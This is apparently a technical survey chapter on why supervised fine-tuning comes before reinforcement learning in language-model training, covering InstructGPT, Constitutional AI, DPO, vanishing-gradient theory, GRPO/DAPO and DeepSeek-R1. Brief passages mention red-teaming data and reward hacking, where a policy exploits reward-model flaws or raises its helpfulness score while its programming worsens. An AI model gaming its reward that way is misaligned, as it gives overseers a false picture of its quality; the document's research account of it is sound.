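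Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, started all their RL runs from context-distilled models. They also used a distilled 52-billion-parameter model to generate the replies in their first dataset, which had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming, where people tried to provoke harmful replies.

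They nevertheless described their fine-tuning as "purely through RL" and saw context distillation as much more like simple prompting. They believed the only essential steps were collecting human feedback, training a preference model (their term for a reward model) and RL. This is a fair description of the human input, since nobody wrote answers for the model to imitate beyond the 14 dialogues. But the distilled model served several of the same purposes as OpenAI's supervised model.

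The initial model mattered much less as a KL reference. Bai and colleagues set the KL penalty's coefficient to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points. On their scale, a 0.1-point difference between two answers means a 52.5% preference for the higher-scoring one. They suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

The initial model may still have shaped the result. For much of training, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. Bai and colleagues suggest that RL in this phase may act much like sampling many answers from the initial model and keeping the best. If so, the initial model must write good answers at least occasionally.

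### Constitutional AI brings the supervised stage back

By December 2022, Anthropic had dropped context distillation from its ordinary RL runs. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that these runs started directly from pretrained models, because distillation had brought little benefit compared with RL and the pretrained models had improved. The resulting models, which learned from human comparisons, were more helpful than the paper's model trained only with supervision.

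For its new method, however, the same paper added a supervised stage. The aim was an assistant that explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them, and that learned this without human labels for harm. The stage works as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. In the paper's example, someone asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
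2. The researchers ask the model to criticize its answer according to a written principle, such as whether it is dangerous or illegal, and then to rewrite it.
3. They repeat this with principles drawn at random from a list of 16, until they have four revisions.
4. They fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on all the revisions, together with answers to ordinary requests so that it stays helpful.

This produced about a million training answers, all written by a model, from 182,831 harmful prompts and 135,296 ordinary ones. The fine-tuned model then generated pairs of answers to harmful prompts. Another model judged which answer in each pair was less harmful, and those judgments trained the preference model for RL.

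"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) says the supervised phase is mainly meant to change the distribution of the model's responses easily and flexibly, "to reduce the need for exploration and the total length of training" in RL. A figure caption adds that this phase gives some control over the model's behavior at the start of RL, which addresses "potential exploration problems". After fine-tuning on revised responses, the model already writes some thoughtful refusals, which RL can then reinforce.

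The researchers had a second reason to start RL from the supervised model, which had also written the answer pairs. They suspected that using the same model for both would work better because the policy's early answers would resemble those the preference model had trained on.

Anthropic had trained the helpful model that wrote all those revisions by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, so a model that had skipped SFT wrote the SFT data for its successor. *Constitutional AI* therefore justifies the supervised stage for one particular behavior, and its baselines are evidence against a general rule that RL on language models needs such a stage.

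### Reasons then and later

The argument from exploration is now a standard explanation for running SFT before RL, but it was not prominent when OpenAI established that order. Stiennon and colleagues describe what the supervised model did and give reasons for the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues say they used demonstrations to show the desired behavior and labeler-written prompts to start the process. Neither group argues, in describing its methods, that RL would fail from a base model. Ranzato and colleagues had made that argument in 2015, but about networks with random parameters, which are a much harder starting point than GPT-3.

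Later papers stated the reasons more generally. *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024) says that developers usually use RL from human feedback only to steer a model that can already do the task to some extent. The paper meets this condition without SFT. It compares several prompts and language models, then uses an effective combination as both the initial policy and the KL reference. This requires no training examples for the task. The general argument therefore supports starting RL from a competent policy, and SFT is one way to get one.

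A direct test of how SFT affects later RL would compare two policies trained with the same prompts and reward model, one starting from a base model and the other from an SFT model. The closest experiment was the 2019 summarization work, in which labelers preferred the models that had skipped SFT, though partly because the labelers rewarded copying. The main results from 2020 to 2022 contain no such comparison for a general assistant, and the practice of running SFT before RL spread without one. *Constitutional AI* ran RL from both base and SFT models, but with different preference models, so its results can't isolate the effect of the supervised stage.

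Cost may be part of the explanation. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days for RL on their larger model and thousands of hours of labelers' time for the comparisons. They also could not afford a different control, a supervised model trained on demonstrations that had taken as much labeler time as the comparisons. Once they had a working supervised model, they would have had little practical reason to pay for another RL run without it.

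### ChatGPT, Llama 2 and DPO

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had trained the model with the InstructGPT method, with slight differences in data collection. For the supervised stage, human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of conversations. ChatGPT's success made this the obvious method to copy. Meta followed the same order for the chat version of Llama 2, which it released with downloadable weights in July 2023. It fine-tuned the model on 27,540 demonstrations, then used more than a million human comparisons for the later stages.

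Public datasets also made the first stage the easiest one to reproduce. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Stanford's Alpaca, which has 52,000 examples, as one of the first chat-style fine-tuning datasets in 2023. According to the textbook, beginners' guides often start with Alpaca because training on it is fast.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removed both the separate reward model and the RL loop, but kept the reference model. It starts from the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

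$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. The reward-model loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

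Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63.

A base model could serve as the reference in the formula, but Rafailov and colleagues used an SFT model where they had one, and otherwise first fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers. One reason is that the comparisons should involve answers the reference model might have written. Another is that the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. If the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the loss also falls to 0.63, even though the model now writes the chosen answer less often. And if a base model gives the chosen answer a probability of one in a billion, doubling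 it still leaves that answer very unlikely. SFT raises the probability of good answers directly, which is why developers who replaced PPO with DPO generally kept the supervised stage before it.

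## 2023: why equal scores stop learning, and how few examples restore it

By 2023, developers had several informal reasons for running SFT before RL, and Razin and colleagues added a mathematical one. They proved that RL learns almost nothing from a prompt when all the model's answers earn about the same reward, even if that reward is low.

### Why the gradient vanishes

As with the tagged answer, treat each complete answer $i$ to a prompt as one option, with a reward $r_i$, a raw score $z_i$ and a probability $p_i$. If $V$ is the model's average reward on the prompt, raising $z_i$ slightly changes that average at the rate

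$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - V)$$

Common answers have a sizeable $p_i$, but if they all earn the same reward, $V$ is almost equal to that reward, so the difference in brackets is close to zero and the product is tiny. The product is also tiny for a much better answer that the model hardly ever writes, because $p_i$ is close to zero even though the difference is large.

SFT escapes this because its push on an example answer, $1-p_i$, doesn't depend on the reward.

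Theorem 1 in the paper covers real networks, which write token by token. For rewards between −1 and 1, it is

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\Big(\text{std}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{2/3}$$

- The left side is the length of the gradient, or how strongly prompt $x$ moves the model's parameters.
- $L$ is the length of the output in tokens.
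- $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network is. It is the largest change in the raw token scores, per unit of change in the parameters, at any point in any possible answer.
- The last factor is the reward standard deviation, which measures how much the scores of the model's answers to this prompt differ. If it falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100.

The average reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so a prompt whose answers all score 0.2 gives as little gradient as one whose answers all score 1.

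The theorem sets an upper limit, often a loose one. If one answer with probability $p$ earns 1 and all others earn 0, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which equals the expected push RL gives that answer. For the tagged answer, whose probability is one in a billion, the last factor in the theorem is 0.001, but the actual push is about one billionth. A large standard deviation doesn't guarantee useful learning, because scores can differ for bad reasons, as they can with learned reward models.

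Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradient for a whole batch of prompts at once, so a prompt that contributes a tiny share of the gradient still contributes a tiny share afterwards. Razin and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for PPO, where the limit is the same at the start of each round of updates.

### Where the scores were equal

Razin and colleagues measured how common the problem was on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They started from two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and Google's T5-base, and estimated the reward standard deviation for each prompt from ten outputs. Three datasets contained many prompts whose rewards had a low average and almost no variation: NarrativeQA (questions about a text), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen.

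The pretrained models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, like the base model that answers a question about the sky with more questions. If all the likely continuations are equally useless, they get roughly the same low score.

On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the size of its change in reward was 0.48 under RL but 0.05 under SFT. RL thus mainly changed rewards on prompts whose scores already varied, while SFT changed rewards largely regardless of that variation. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods, because most prompts with little variation already had a high reward and little room to improve.

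Razin and colleagues then tried three standard remedies on NarrativeQA. They raised the learning rate to between 10 and 1,000 times the default. They raised the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities and makes its outputs more varied. They added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability widely. Each range below covers three settings.

| Training on NarrativeQA | Average reward on training prompts |
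|---|---|
| RL, default settings | 0.101 |
| RL, higher learning rate | 0.012 to 0.053 |
| RL, higher temperature | 0.044 to 0.077 |
| RL, entropy bonus | 0.011 to 0.080 |
| SFT, then RL with default settings | 0.537 |

None of the remedies beat the default. A higher learning rate enlarges the updates from every prompt, so prompts with little variation in score still contribute almost nothing. Raising temperature or entropy produces more varied text, but there are so many possible outputs that random variation rarely leads to a good one.

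### Is the problem only bad luck in sampling?

Razin and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation for these results, that RL failed only because it never happened to sample a good answer. They used classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the expected gradient exactly, without sampling.

One task used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers first trained a network with several "correct" labels per image, the true one plus random ones, so that it learned to divide its probability evenly among them. In the second stage, they chose a single correct label for each image and gave the network a reward of 1 for choosing it and −1 for choosing any other. This label was among the first-stage labels for some images but not for others. In the latter case, every label the network was likely to choose earned −1.

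RL soon learned the first group of images but could not reach a high reward on the second in a reasonable time. SFT quickly learned both. The same happened with a network for color photographs and a small language model that rated how similar two sentences were. Computing the gradients exactly did not help, because they were too small.

The paper also proves that, for a simplified linear model, the time RL needs grows at least in proportion to $1/\text{std}^2$, while the time SFT needs grows no faster than $\ln(1/\text{std})$. Ignoring constants, a standard deviation of 0.001 gives a million steps for RL and about seven for SFT.

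### One percent of the examples

If SFT helps mainly by making scores vary, a small amount of it should be enough. Razin and colleagues tested this by cutting SFT to 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labeled prompts. On NarrativeQA, RL then reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full SFT stage.

SFT on NarrativeQA trains on reference answers, so part of the final reward could come from SFT itself. But the gain during RL was roughly 5 to 18 times as large with SFT as without it, depending on the amount of SFT. The shortened SFT stage also left far fewer prompts with nearly equal scores. These results are good evidence that SFT prepares a model for RL, at least on tasks that pretrained models tend to ignore.

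GPT-2 and T5-base were small even in 2023, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. The experiments therefore did not cover the setting in which OpenAI had established the order of SFT before RL. A larger base model may answer more questions without SFT, and then its scores would vary from the start. Razin and colleagues also note that they did not try every possible remedy.

### A thousand examples, or a few in the prompt

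In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about how much data is needed, but without using RL. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. Most came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and the researchers wrote 200 in the uniform style of a helpful assistant.

People compared the resulting model with others on 300 prompts. They rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer it to a LLaMA model of the same size trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples.

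Zhou and colleagues explained this with what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which kind of format to use with people. Further experiments fit this idea:

- A smaller LLaMA model did not improve when they gave it up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples. More varied prompts and better answers did help.
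- The original 1,000 examples contained no conversations of more than one turn. Adding 30 such conversations raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45.2% to 76.1%.

URIAL, the prompting method from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, goes further and changes no parameters. It puts a few example exchanges in the prompt, and the paper presents its success as support for the same hypothesis. This suggests that a suitable prompt might do some of what SFT does, since both make proper answers more likely before RL begins.

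The evidence for the hypothesis has weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues say their model is less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer. The model also gave unsafe answers to 4 of 10 malicious prompts. Asking people which of two answers they prefer tests style and helpfulness better than it tests knowledge.

Later RL results are harder to reconcile with the broad claim that training after pretraining only selects a format. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied RL to the base model Qwen2.5-32B and raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, from near 0% to 50%. They report that the model began to check and revise its reasoning, which it had hardly ever done early in training. This doesn't prove that RL created the ability, because the base model may have had it and rarely used it. But a change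 this large is more than a change of format. The results are easier to reconcile with the narrower claim that a small amount of SFT is enough to teach a model the form of an answer.

### Sixteen answers to one problem

The problem of equal scores is easy to see in GRPO because it compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model has probability $p$ of solving a mathematics problem, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The chance that all $G$ rollouts are wrong is $(1-p)^G$.

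| Chance of solving the problem | All wrong with 16 rollouts | All wrong with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 0.1% |

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong or all correct. If each answer has a probability $p = 0.9$ of being correct, 18.5% of groups of 16 will be all correct.

If exactly one of 16 answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.9375/0.242, or about 3.9, and each wrong answer gets −0.26. The advantages would be the same with rewards of 1 and −1, or of 100 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales differences between rewards, but it cannot create one when all 16 rewards are zero.

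This division does help when successes are rare. At $p = 0.001$, it raises the average push towards the correct answer across all groups from roughly 0.001 to 0.004. That push is still very weak, and nearly all of it comes from the 1.6% of groups that contain a success.

*What Broke & Why* describes a run in which even those groups never appeared. The task was far beyond the base model's abilities, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The book notes that a flat reward is normal early in a run. In this run, however, every answer in every group was wrong, so nothing could have ended the flat stretch.

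### Throwing the useless groups away

DAPO, the method Yu and colleagues used, samples 16 answers per prompt, drops every prompt whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and draws new prompts until it has a full batch. They did this mainly because prompts with all-correct answers became more common as the model improved, leaving fewer useful prompts in each batch.

This step, called dynamic sampling, raised the AIME score from 42 to 50 when the researchers added it as the last of five changes to GRPO. It required more sampling, but the model needed fewer updates, so total training time hardly changed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no gain in accuracy from dynamic sampling with groups of eight. But the paper describes the method as removing individual correct answers from a group, whereas DAPO removes whole prompts, so it may have tested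 something else.

Discarding uniform groups keeps them from diluting the batch, but it does not help the model solve the problems in them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism and argues that DAPO concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. If the model solved every problem with a probability of 0.001, filling one DAPO batch of 512 prompts would take more than 500,000 answers to about 32,000 prompts, nearly twice the 17,000 problems in its dataset.

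*Reinforce-Ada* therefore varies the number of answers it samples per prompt. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead gives extra weight to rare correct answers on hard problems. Both methods still need the model to produce at least one correct answer.

### Can a better algorithm avoid the search?

The theorem of Razin and colleagues concerns gradient methods that learn from the policy's own samples, so a more deliberate way of exploring might do better. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how much better any algorithm could do. They measured coverage with the coefficient

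$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^*$ is the best policy under a KL penalty. If the starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and the best policy nearly always solves it, $C$ is just under 1,000. This is roughly how many answers one must draw from the starting model to see a good one by chance.

Foster and colleagues distinguish how many answers an algorithm has to sample from how many of those answers need a reward. Even without good coverage, an algorithm that looks for informative answers can learn from relatively few rewards, which matters when people have to supply them. But the number of sampled answers cannot fall much below $C$ or a limit set by the KL penalty, whichever is lower, unless the algorithm gets rewards for a large share of all possible answers.

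In the proof, only one of many possible answers is good, and the algorithm doesn't know which one. It can either keep sampling from the starting model until the good answer appears, or search through the possible parameter settings for one that makes that answer likely. That search grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

The paper also gives an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this minimum. It samples many pairs of answers but gets rewards only for pairs that differ enough from those it has already scored. Extra sampling can therefore make up for limited feedback, but only if the starting model sometimes produces good answers.

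These results hold for a simplified model, equivalent to a language model in which training changes only the last layer. The starting model in the theorem can come from either pretraining or SFT, and the result depends on how much probability that model assigns to good answers.

Under further assumptions, coverage of single tokens can replace coverage of whole answers. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of one in eight, has a probability of about one in a billion. But an algorithm that can return to a promising partial answer and try different continuations would not have to find all ten tokens at once.

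### When every answer fails

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried this kind of step-by-step credit on a task the model never solved. They excluded SFT to see what else could work. The model had to find a path from the center of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its branches. With ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the right path. They call this their base model, but it had already been instruction-tuned.

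They tested four methods, and all four failed:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, served as the plain baseline.
- VinePPO restarts the model from points within an answer and credits each step with the change in its success rate. Since every restart also failed, the change was always zero.
- Rewarding Progress does the same but lets a second model finish the answers. Even with a second model that solved 65% or 85% of the problems, the trained model ended up repeating characters.
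- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards getting at least one of several answers right, to encourage variety. It was unstable, and stabilizing it did not lead to any successes.

All four worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. On the large graphs, the successful approach was to add easier problems to the training set and leave Dr. GRPO unchanged.

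| Problems added to the large graphs | Did the model learn the large graphs? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No |
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Yes |
| All three kinds | Yes |

When trained on graphs with two branches, the model often learned to check two branches and then answer. When the branches had two nodes each, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. Neither habit works on a large graph. Graphs with five branches of five nodes required a proper search, which also worked on large graphs. A model trained only on these graphs already solved about 65% of the large ones.

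RL can therefore still work on problems the model never solves at first, provided that it can already solve some easier, related ones. This is consistent with the proof by Foster and colleagues, which uses a single prompt and so leaves no easier problem to learn from. However, Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one small model on one artificial puzzle, and they say it is unclear whether the result extends to mathematics or code.

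Another way to get a signal from failures is to rewrite the prompt so that the failed answer satisfies it. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this for instructions with several requirements. Suppose a prompt asks for a critique in two labeled paragraphs, all in capital letters, and the model writes two labeled paragraphs with normal capitalization. An all-or-nothing reward gives this answer zero. The paper's method, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), removes the capitals requirement from the prompt and trains on the same answer as a success. It also keeps the original failure in the training data.

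The obvious alternative is partial credit for each requirement met. But two answers can then earn the same score while failing in different ways, and the score alone does not reveal which requirement each one missed. HiR did better than both kinds of reward on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check:

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | RL, all or nothing | RL, partial credit | HiR |
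|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 71.2 | 73.0 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 86.3 |

The method works only on tasks that divide into separate requirements. It suits mathematics poorly, because a wrong answer to a problem is rarely the right answer to an easily found variant of it. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method only on three models that had already been through instruction training. A base model's failed answers might not meet any of the requirements.

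## January 2025: DeepSeek-R1-Zero skips the supervised stage and DeepSeek-R1 restores it

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported applying RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that could already solve some hard problems. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025), an independent study of the company's reasoning model, lists DeepSeek-V3-Base at 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for any one token. Before any RL, the model averaged 15.6% on AIME 2024. If it had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, all 16 answers in a group would be wrong only 6.6% of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, so some groups would still be entirely wrong, but GRPO had correct answers to reinforce from the start.

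### Why DeepSeek left SFT out

DeepSeek's earlier work had followed the usual order. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traces the project back to DeepSeekMath, where the company ran GRPO after SFT on mathematics.

The first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives two practical reasons for removing the supervised stage. Supervised data take a long time to gather, and starting from the base model lets researchers watch reasoning develop without influence from SFT.

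Guo, Yang and colleagues added a hypothesis in the version that *Nature* published in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They suggest that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit a model's exploration, and that unrestricted RL is better at bringing out new patterns.

This reverses the coverage argument, because SFT makes some solutions less likely when it makes others more likely. Written solutions to mathematics problems usually leave out false starts and second attempts. A model fine-tuned on these solutions would produce both less often, so RL would have fewer of them to reward.

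The hypothesis is plausible, but "unrestricted" is relative for a model pretrained on human text, probably including some chat text.

### Training R1-Zero

DeepSeek put every training question into the same short template. The template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant in which the assistant first thinks about the question and then answers it, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The question follows after a label for the user, and the model starts writing after a label for the assistant.

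R1-Zero's template makes an answer the natural continuation of the document for a base model, much as URIAL's prompt does, so it partly replaced the SFT that R1-Zero skipped. DeepSeek limited the template to format and didn't ask for reflection or recommend any problem-solving method, because it wanted to see which habits would develop during RL.

The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format:

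$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{accuracy}}(x,y) + r_{\text{format}}(x,y)$$

Suppose each part of the reward is worth 1 and all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, but eight have their reasoning inside the tags. Those eight get an advantage of +1 and the other eight get −1. The model can therefore learn the format even from problems it can't solve, which it couldn't do with an accuracy reward alone.

DeepSeek's reasoning questions for RL are all in Chinese or English. They include 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic questions. Rules can score all of them. On a science question with four options, a model that only guesses is right a quarter of the time, so a group of 16 answers will almost always have mixed scores. Some of the rewarded answers will be lucky guesses.

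DeepSeek used no neural reward model for R1-Zero because, it says, a policy may learn to exploit such a model's flaws during large-scale RL, and retraining the reward model takes extra computing power and complicates the process. For similar reasons, it gave up on process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. It also had trouble defining a single step and deciding whether an intermediate step was correct.

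The company also tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo, in which the model explores several ways to continue a partial answer. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and capping their number could trap the search in poor solutions. The search also needed a value model to estimate how promising each partial answer was, and DeepSeek found that model hard to train. R1-Zero's training instead used a simpler procedure, in which the model wrote complete answers that were then scored.

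The model generated 16 answers to each question, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Late in the run, DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens. Training took 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, at a cost DeepSeek estimates at $202,000. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) reports 2.788 million GPU-hours for pretraining, so this run used about 4% as many.

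### Better at mathematics, worse as an assistant

Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. In the January version of the paper, the average after training was 71.0%, which affects one of the comparisons below.

Accuracy on easier problems improved little because the model could already solve most of them. On MATH, a dataset with five levels of difficulty, accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% at level 4 and from about 55% to 90% at level 5. If each answer has a 55% chance of being right, a group of 16 will almost never be all wrong. R1-Zero had good coverage on many problems, so it is a poor test of the claim that RL fails without coverage.

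The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek found that ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

In one example, which DeepSeek calls an "aha moment", an intermediate version of the model stops partway through solving an algebra problem and starts again from the original equation. The word counts show that such behavior became more common, but not how much of the gain in accuracy it caused.

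R1-Zero was much less successful as a general assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Training had rewarded only reasoning tasks, and Guo and colleagues say this limited its performance in writing and open-ended question answering.

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because the company made this chat model from the same base with conventional post-training, including SFT. In the table, IFEval again measures instruction-following, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard use a GPT-4 model to compare answers to open-ended prompts, and Aider-Polyglot tests programming in several languages.

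| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| IFEval | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 24.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 85.5 | 53.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 12.2 |

R1-Zero scored twice as high on competition mathematics but did far worse on everything else in the table. Its scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard may be somewhat misleading, because DeepSeek showed the judge only the part of each response after the reasoning, and R1-Zero put only its final answer there. The judge therefore had little basis for a high score, even if the reasoning was good.

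### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek trained its second model, R1, in four stages. It labels the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

1. **Cold-start SFT (Dev1).** DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand long worked examples.
2. **Reasoning RL (Dev2).** It then trained Dev1 in much the same way as R1-Zero, with an additional reward for reasoning in one language.
3. **A second SFT stage (Dev3).** The model from stage 2 wrote several answers to each of a large set of reasoning questions. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct and readable ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on all of them.
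4. **A second RL stage (R1).** DeepSeek trained Dev3 on a mixture of reasoning questions, which rules scored, and general prompts, for which it used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Marjanović and colleagues point out that stage 3 starts again from the base model. The parameters DeepSeek trained in the first two stages therefore don't carry over to R1. Those stages affect R1 only through the answers the stage 2 model wrote. Anthropic had done something similar for *Constitutional AI*, where a model trained with RL wrote the supervised data for its successor.

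The second dataset was much larger than the cold-start dataset. It contained 804,745 examples, about 60 times the number of prompts that OpenAI used in the supervised stage of InstructGPT. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens. Three quarters of them were mathematics or code.

In stage 4, the helpfulness reward model scored only the part of the response after the reasoning, to interfere less with the model's reasoning. The harmlessness reward model scored the whole response. DeepSeek found that a policy could raise its helpfulness score while getting worse at programming.

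### How DeepSeek made the cold-start data

According to the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company explored several ways to collect the worked examples: putting a long example in a prompt, asking models directly for detailed answers with reflection and verification, and collecting readable outputs from R1-Zero. Human annotators then refined the results.

The later version describes the process in more detail:

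- R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of reasoning questions. DeepSeek used a sampling temperature of 1.0 to get varied attempts.
- Automatic filters kept solutions with a correct final answer and a readable format. A program for symbolic algebra compared mathematical answers, while other rules removed text that repeated itself or mixed languages.
- Human annotators rewrote reasoning in a more natural, conversational style.
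- DeepSeek used these rewritten examples to prompt a language model to rewrite more reasoning in the same way. It also had DeepSeek-V3 translate the reasoning into the language of the question and write a short, well-formatted solution that added no new steps.
- People checked the model-written examples again.

DeepSeek needed tests to tell which solutions to programming problems were correct. It collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two competition sites whose original tests were not public. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated possible tests. DeepSeek removed the tests that known correct solutions failed, then chose tests that known incorrect solutions failed.

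DeepSeek handled very easy questions, such as 1 + 1, separately because long reasoning about them would be a bad example. It put short worked examples in a prompt and had DeepSeek-V3 imitate them.

The rewriting also changed the voice of the reasoning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek preferred the first person because users find it more intuitive and engaging, but acknowledges that it may lead them to trust the model too much. DeepSeek also says the vivid reasoning mainly reflects its engineers' choices, so R1's conversational self-questioning may not have come from RL alone.

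Marjanović and colleagues note that the exact composition of the cold-start dataset is unknown. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers told the R1 paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from those models.

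If the published description is accurate, R1-Zero produced much of the reasoning in the cold-start data, and people and other models mainly made it easier to read. In InstructGPT's supervised stage, by contrast, labelers wrote the answers themselves.

### Was the cold start for stability or for users?

According to the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek added cold-start data to make the output readable and improve performance, as well as to prevent early instability. DeepSeek reported better results than R1-Zero after designing the form of the examples with "human priors", meaning people's ideas of what good reasoning looks like. It also asked whether a small amount of good data could make training converge faster.

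According to the later version, the motivation was "primarily product-driven", with an emphasis on the user's experience. Guo and colleagues likewise present R1 as a response to R1-Zero's poor readability, mixed languages and narrow skills.

These accounts are compatible, since examples would help with both instability and poor readability. But the evidence for instability is thin. The January version has no experiment comparing early RL with and without cold-start data, and it describes R1-Zero's progress on AIME as "steady and consistent". Wang and Kantarcioglu repeat the instability explanation in their March 2025 review without new evidence. The readability explanation is much better supported, because DeepSeek documents the problem and designed its data filters to address it.

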